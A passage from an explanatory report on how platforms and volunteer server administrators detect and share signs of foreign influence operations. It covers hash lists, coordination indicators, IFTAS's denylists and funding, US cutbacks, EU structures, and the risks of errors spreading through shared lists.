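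Lists also tend to grow. GIFCT's first list covered images and videos by groups under UN sanctions. In 2019 it added material that attackers film themselves, and later their manifestos and web links to listed content. Each addition is easy to defend, but the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that lists can gradually extend to uses with weaker justifications, and that governments are increasingly interested in them. Countries already define terrorism differently, and a list of "foreign influence" would be even more tempting to a government that wants to discredit its critics. Civil society groups have complained that moderation of extremist content already destroys evidence of war crimes and silences criticism of governments.

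### Forged items and human review

A shared hash list could include only forgeries, such as a report with a stolen CNN logo, a fabricated official letter or a video in which AI imitates a real professor's voice. These are deceptive regardless of who made them, so moderators wouldn't have to identify the source before listing them. The list would cover much of what Matryoshka posts but little of what the NAEBC accounts posted, because mocking cartoons aren't forgeries.

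Journalists and fact-checkers also post forged videos to expose them, which Matryoshka's operators seem to want. Automatically deleting matches would remove these corrections along with the fakes. The Oversight Board holds that misleading AI-generated content isn't in itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, and it wanted the Haifa video labeled with a warning rather than removed. For most forgeries, a label that links to the evidence is therefore a better response to a match than deletion.

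The other reply is to use matches only to flag posts for human review. Paudel and colleagues designed their program this way because the same image can be misinformation, satire or harmless, depending on the context. A moderator who opens a flagged post can see whether the account belongs to a reporter or has posted ten listed videos in a week. But the platforms that most need shared lists have the fewest people to review matches. The Global Network Initiative makes the same point about small platforms. An overworked administrator may delete whatever is flagged without reviewing it.

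A shorter list greatly reduces this workload. The service with 1,000 uploads a day would have 40 false matches a day with a list of 400,000 items, but only one every ten days with a list of 1,000 confirmed forgeries. A volunteer could manage that, though real matches would add to the work during a campaign. The owners of a short list can also check each item properly and publish their reasons for including it.

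One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion argued that not using hash lists probably carries larger human rights risks than using them, especially where children or violence are concerned. The argument is much weaker for memes, because failing to detect a cartoon that 57 people see does little harm, while wrongly deleting a lawful one harms the person who posted it. It is stronger for a forged announcement that a polling station has closed, which, within hours, could stop people from voting.

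## Sharing signs of coordination between platforms

Hash lists fail against an operator who generates new pictures and text for every account. But the operator still has to open accounts, host websites and publish posts, which leaves traces. Traces that organisations can share with each other, such as domains, account names and patterns of posting times, are called indicators.

### Traces that survive new wording

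The French agency's invented news sites all ran behind a single deployment, meaning one published project at a web host. Anthropic found that the deployment's identifier tied about 70 sites to the same operator, and rewriting the articles would not have changed the identifier. Most of the accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July 2025, when the agency was registering the sites.

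| Indicator | Published example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of new accounts | Six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025 | A company launching several pages at once |
| Posts minutes apart | Near-identical articles on several of the French agency's sites within three minutes | Outlets that publish the same agency story automatically |
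| Shared hosting | One deployment identifier for about 70 sites | A web designer with many clients |
| Reused account | A Facebook page called "Farmtown5" that became "Kenya Watchtower" | An owner with a new interest |
| Reused domain | Supposedly unrelated Telegram channels that all linked to REST Media | Readers who like the same outlet |

Timing can rule out chance but not a common source. Suppose three unconnected sites each publish an article on the same subject at a random minute of the same day. Three minutes is a fraction w = 3/1,440 of a day, and the chance that all three articles appear within three minutes of each other is

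3w² − 2w³ ≈ 0.000013,

or about one in 77,000. Three newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency would do it every day, though. The three-minute gap between the French agency's articles is convincing mainly because the sites claimed to be independent newsrooms and shared a host.

Moderators can combine weak indicators in the same way. IFTAS lists several for the suspected Pravda accounts on Mastodon, including a throwaway email address and a first follow that goes to the bridge to Bluesky. Suppose that one new account in 1,000 belongs to the operation. Of the operation's accounts, 90% have a throwaway address and 80% follow the bridge first, compared with 2% and 1% of ordinary accounts. These numbers are invented. The odds that an account with both traits belongs to the operation are

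(1 / 999) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.80 / 0.01) ≈ 3.6,

which is a probability of about 78%. With the throwaway address alone, it would be about 4%. The multiplication assumes that the two traits are unrelated among ordinary users. People who care about privacy may well have both, which would lower the result.

Email addresses can also reveal a connection between accounts that use different domains. A domain's MX record identifies the server that handles its email, so throwaway domains with the same MX record use the same mail service. IFTAS advises administrators to look for shared records and use them to flag or block new registrations.

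Published indicators stop working when operators change their methods. The Pravda accounts' habit of following the bridge was a useful indicator from autumn 2025 until November 2026, when the operators began registering directly on independent Bluesky hosts. Such changes could become much faster. In computer security, Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Nobody has documented an influence operation that does the same with its accounts. Replacing domains, hosting and aged accounts also takes more money or time than replacing a few lines of text.

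### From a lead to a ban

No single company sees a whole operation, so investigators depend on each other's leads. Anthropic may see a campaign's plans and drafts but loses sight of it once the material is online, while a social network usually sees the published material but not the planning behind it.

A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate the Russian operation in Africa that published articles under the name of a fictitious Dr Manuel Godsin. The operation's Facebook pages posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, and Facebook showed that some of their administrators were in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI had information that Facebook did not, including instructions in Russian that the ChatGPT user attributed to a manager. Meta banned the pages and OpenAI banned the account.

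The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini, so Google may have held a third piece of the evidence. OpenAI does not mention contacting the African news sites that printed Godsin's articles, although those sites gave the operation most of its reach.

| Who had the lead | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | OpenAI | A ban on the ChatGPT account behind the African articles |
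| All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian mercenaries | Anthropic | A ban on the operator of the radio campaign in the Central African Republic |
| Antibot4Navalny, volunteers who track Russian bots | IFTAS | The discovery of more affected Mastodon servers |
| Anthropic | Platforms and research partners | Indicators for the Bangladeshi videos and the Iranian campaigns, with no published outcome |
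| IFTAS | Administrators of Mastodon servers | Suspension of roughly 60% of the known accounts |

Researchers supplied two of these five leads. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that the mercenary company Wagner created and funded the radio station in 2017. Anthropic's investigators then confirmed who was using Claude for it.

The table also shows a gap in public reporting. Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's domains and X accounts and made the full list available separately, but it doesn't report whether X removed the accounts or whether the host took down the sites. An indicator is useful only if someone acts on it, and outsiders can rarely check whether anyone has without looking up each account.

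Governments can share information that companies don't have, such as intelligence about who pays for a campaign. In 2020 the FBI warned the large platforms about NAEBC, but Gab's founder later said that law enforcement hadn't told Gab about the network. This suggests a gap in information sharing, because the known exchanges mostly connect large companies with each other and with a few research groups.

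### What reaches small services

Anthropic passes indicators to unnamed "industry and research partners." Its cases mostly involve large platforms such as X, YouTube and Facebook, and there is no public evidence that a volunteer-run server has received anything directly from an AI company. IFTAS is the main channel for the fediverse and independent Bluesky hosts.

IFTAS's *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)* describes a group of server administrators, developers, hosting companies and security specialists who exchange warnings on subjects including coordinated fake accounts, disinformation and spam. Members join by invitation and need the messaging app Signal. Anyone can follow the group's public advisories, which IFTAS posts under the hashtag SW_ISAC_Advisory.

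The group marks each warning with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use to limit who sees sensitive information:

- Red is for the people in the conversation only.
- Amber allows members to tell their own organisation and its clients, and a stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green allows sharing within the community but not in public.
- Clear has no special restrictions.

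These rules keep campaign operators from learning what investigators know, but they also slow down warnings. An administrator who learns of ten fake accounts under an amber marking can delete any on their own server but needs permission to tell the volunteer who runs another server.

In January 2026, IFTAS stopped reporting suspected Pravda accounts one by one because it took too long to record and report each account. Administrators could instead ask for access to its database, and in April it published a list of the accounts it was monitoring. It also focused on identifying servers that nobody manages. Ending individual reports saves IFTAS a lot of work, but administrators now have to look for the accounts themselves.

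### Denylists

In the IFTAS survey, 58% of services used denylists (shared lists of servers to block) in 2025, up from 50% a year earlier. Moderators ranked shared lists third among the resources they needed, and data on suspicious internet addresses and email domains third among the tools they needed. One moderator asked for "a way to share and receive moderation decisions between instances [servers] we trust."

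Besides its list of abandoned servers, IFTAS maintains a list of dangerous servers by hand. It also automatically compiles a list called CARIAD from the blocks on established servers. IFTAS counts only servers that are at least six months old, block others and don't appear on its own denylists. Administrators can choose a version of CARIAD that contains the servers blocked by 51%, 66% or 80% of this group.

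A blocklist based on agreement among administrators reacts late to a new campaign, because many of them have to block a server before it is listed. IFTAS estimated that only 5% of servers had blocked the known sources of the pro-Russian accounts. If the servers that CARIAD observes behaved similarly, none of those sources would reach its lowest threshold. The observed servers may be more vigilant than average, but the hand-made lists are probably more useful against new operations, though they depend on somebody having time to make them.

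The automatic list has also had technical trouble. In July 2026, IFTAS (2026) told administrators to stop using the CARIAD web service immediately because it was broken, and replaced it with downloadable files. IFTAS is also working on reputation signals that would help administrators judge unfamiliar servers.

Planned improvements to Mastodon should make the lists easier to use. According to Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026), a German public fund is paying the project €614,000 for this and other work. By the end of 2026, administrators should be able to subscribe to shared blocklists and either apply them automatically or review each suggestion. A service that scans posts for spam and illegal material is due by mid-2027. Other fediverse projects can apply for €90,000 of the money to support the new protocols.

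### Indicator files, DISARM and ROOST

Meta has published domains and other indicators from its investigations in files that anyone can download. An administrator can search a server for links to these domains without belonging to any sharing group. Campaign operators can read the files too, so the files are most useful for finding old accounts and showing researchers how a network is connected.

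DISARM, an open catalogue of the methods that influence operators use, gives investigators a shared vocabulary. It is modelled on ATT&CK, which security teams use to describe computer break-ins. EEAS defines tactics as an operator's goals at each stage, techniques as the actions that serve those goals, and procedures as particular combinations of techniques that may be unique to one operator. In these terms, an analyst would record that the French agency set up fake news sites, invented journalists and coordinated its posts. That description remains true after the agency abandons every domain, but a volunteer can't use it to work out which account to delete.

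Investigators can store descriptions and indicators together in STIX, a data format for exchanging information about cyberattacks. It breaks an incident into parts, such as an account, a domain and a technique, which software can read and compare with other incidents. STIX is most useful to organisations with analysts and a database. For a fediverse administrator, a plain list of servers that Mastodon can import is more useful.

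ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI and Discord, offers free moderation software. One of its tools, Osprey, began at Discord and lets a service write rules that combine several signals. For example, a rule could send an account to a moderator if it has a throwaway address and follows the bridge first, which is a simplified form of the calculation above.

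The software doesn't include a list of current campaigns, and somebody has to install it, maintain it and write the rules. It would suit a company with a few engineers or a group of servers that share one installation. Someone who runs a server for 60 friends would do better to require approval for new accounts.

### What IFTAS can afford

IFTAS's finances limit how much of this reaches volunteers. In early 2025, IFTAS (2025) put its budget at $1.2 million for that year, $1.4 million for 2026 and $1.9 million for 2027. The money would have paid for content analysts, software staff and full-time management. IFTAS's plans included disinformation detection and a platform for exchanging threat information.

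IFTAS announced that it would close several services because it hadn't raised enough money. It reported that its community had given just over $5,000 in extra donations since January, about 0.4% of the year's budget. The closures included its content classification service, a labelling service for Bluesky and the hosted version of FediCheck, which let administrators subscribe to denylists. In January 2026, with only one unpaid full-time worker left, IFTAS called itself "critically underfunded".

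The alerts, the denylists and the survey have continued, and IFTAS was still publishing new findings on 5 December 2026. But if one person falls ill or gives up, hundreds of servers could lose their main source of warnings. IFTAS lacks money for the people who investigate accounts, and the German grant to Mastodon doesn't solve this problem because it pays for software that distributes lists.

### What the United States closed

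Large companies have also lost a source of leads. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. According to the order, quoted by NPR (2025), the aim was to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end risks of "further weaponization". The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, along with ten regional election security advisers.

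That April, the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Critics had accused the centre of censoring American conservatives. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the closure as a return to free speech principles. CNN (2026) reports that Donald Trump's first administration had set up several of the teams and procedures that his second was cutting, including the FBI team.

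The government hasn't given up this work entirely. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered its cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). Military agencies can watch foreign operators, but a social network's moderators are unlikely to contact them first. Two weeks later, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

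Senior Democrats in Congress also thought the companies were backsliding on election security. A few weeks before the November elections, they asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

Research capacity has also shrunk. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the NAEBC accounts with Graphika, had lost its leading staff by mid-2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries into its work. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, began cancelling grants for studies of misinformation. However, Graphika, DFRLab and researchers at Clemson University were still exposing new campaigns in 2026.

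It is hard to tell how much these losses have helped foreign operators, because nobody can count the operations that government tips would have revealed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the federal government has a distinct advantage in detecting operations and was underprepared for the 2026 elections. Yet X, OpenAI and Graphika all exposed suspected Chinese activity aimed at Americans that year, so private companies evidently took over some of the government's work. Small platforms probably lost little, since they seem to have received few tips to begin with.

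### What Europe has built

In Europe, by contrast, the EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels, and encoded them all in STIX. France has a dedicated unit, VIGINUM, and European research organisations exchange findings through their own centre, the FIMI-ISAC. A December 2026 issue of *Disinfo Update*, the newsletter of the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, noted an OECD study of how the Netherlands could set up its own unit, drawing on French, Lithuanian and Swedish experience.

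EEAS attributed only 35% of the incidents to a state, 29% to Russia and 6% to China. For the rest, analysts can still use what EEAS calls an information manipulation set, a collection of accounts, tools and habits that seem to come from one source, even if that source is unknown. A platform can then act against a network because its accounts are deceptive and connected, without waiting for proof that a government is behind them.

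EEAS's "deterrence playbook" also proposes making operations more expensive by using sanctions, police action and regulation against the intermediaries and service providers that support them. These measures could help where moderation can't, for example with a website that its operators moderate themselves.

The results are uneven. Spain's national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act before the general election of 29 November 2026, and a November issue of the EU DisinfoLab newsletter described the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act as understaffed. Most of the content EEAS records is on X, so its data are of limited use to someone who runs a Mastodon server.

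### Mistakes that spread with the list

Sharing indicators between platforms spreads errors as easily as correct warnings. Only about 0.7% of IFTAS's suspected Pravda accounts are known to be mistakes. A person wrongly flagged on one server loses one account, but if 200 servers act on the same list, the person disappears from all of them and has to persuade 200 administrators to reverse the decision.

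Lists of servers can do more damage, since one entry affects everyone on the server. IFTAS asks for appeals in English and considers only those sent from an email address that the server publishes. An accurate entry can still be unwelcome. The CARIAD list includes Threads, Meta's social network, because many established servers block it, so an administrator who imports the list without checking would cut off users who want to talk to friends there. Subscribing to a list is safer than importing it once as a file, because subscribers also receive corrections.

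Sharing signs of coordination also puts privacy at risk, because the most useful indicators are often personal data such as email addresses, IP addresses and log-in times, and some will belong to innocent people. A few respondents to the IFTAS survey distrusted the organisation, and one accused it of "building mechanisms for government/corporate control". IFTAS replied that everything it offers is optional.

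IFTAS worries about a related problem it calls commercial capture, in which volunteers could come to depend on moderation services from a few corporations because nothing else can handle the volume. Openly licensed tools like ROOST's reduce this risk for software but not for information. Only AI companies can see what operators type into their models, and they decide which cases to publish and who gets the details.

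Cooperation can also become a political liability. In December 2026, CBS News' *USAID documents reveal agency's push to control "disinformation"* reported on internal emails in which officials of the US aid agency discussed countering disinformation. Companies that expect their own emails to be reported on in this way may share less with governments. Sharing only evidence of coordination, such as shared hosting or sign-up times, is easier to defend than sharing judgments about opinions, but critics can still object that officials shouldn't be choosing which networks to report.

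### Platforms that know and don't act

Some platforms fail to block accounts they already know about. In late 2026, France's media regulator, Arcom, issued formal notices requiring Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts of Russian media and individuals under EU sanctions. The platforms had either ignored its earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money. Arcom had told them which accounts it meant, so better detection would have made no difference.

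On the fediverse, other servers can cut off a server whose administrator ignores a warning, which gives them some protection and the administrator a reason to reconsider. Gab and Telegram don't depend on other servers in this way, so if they decline to act on an indicator, pressure has to come from regulators, hosting companies and app stores.
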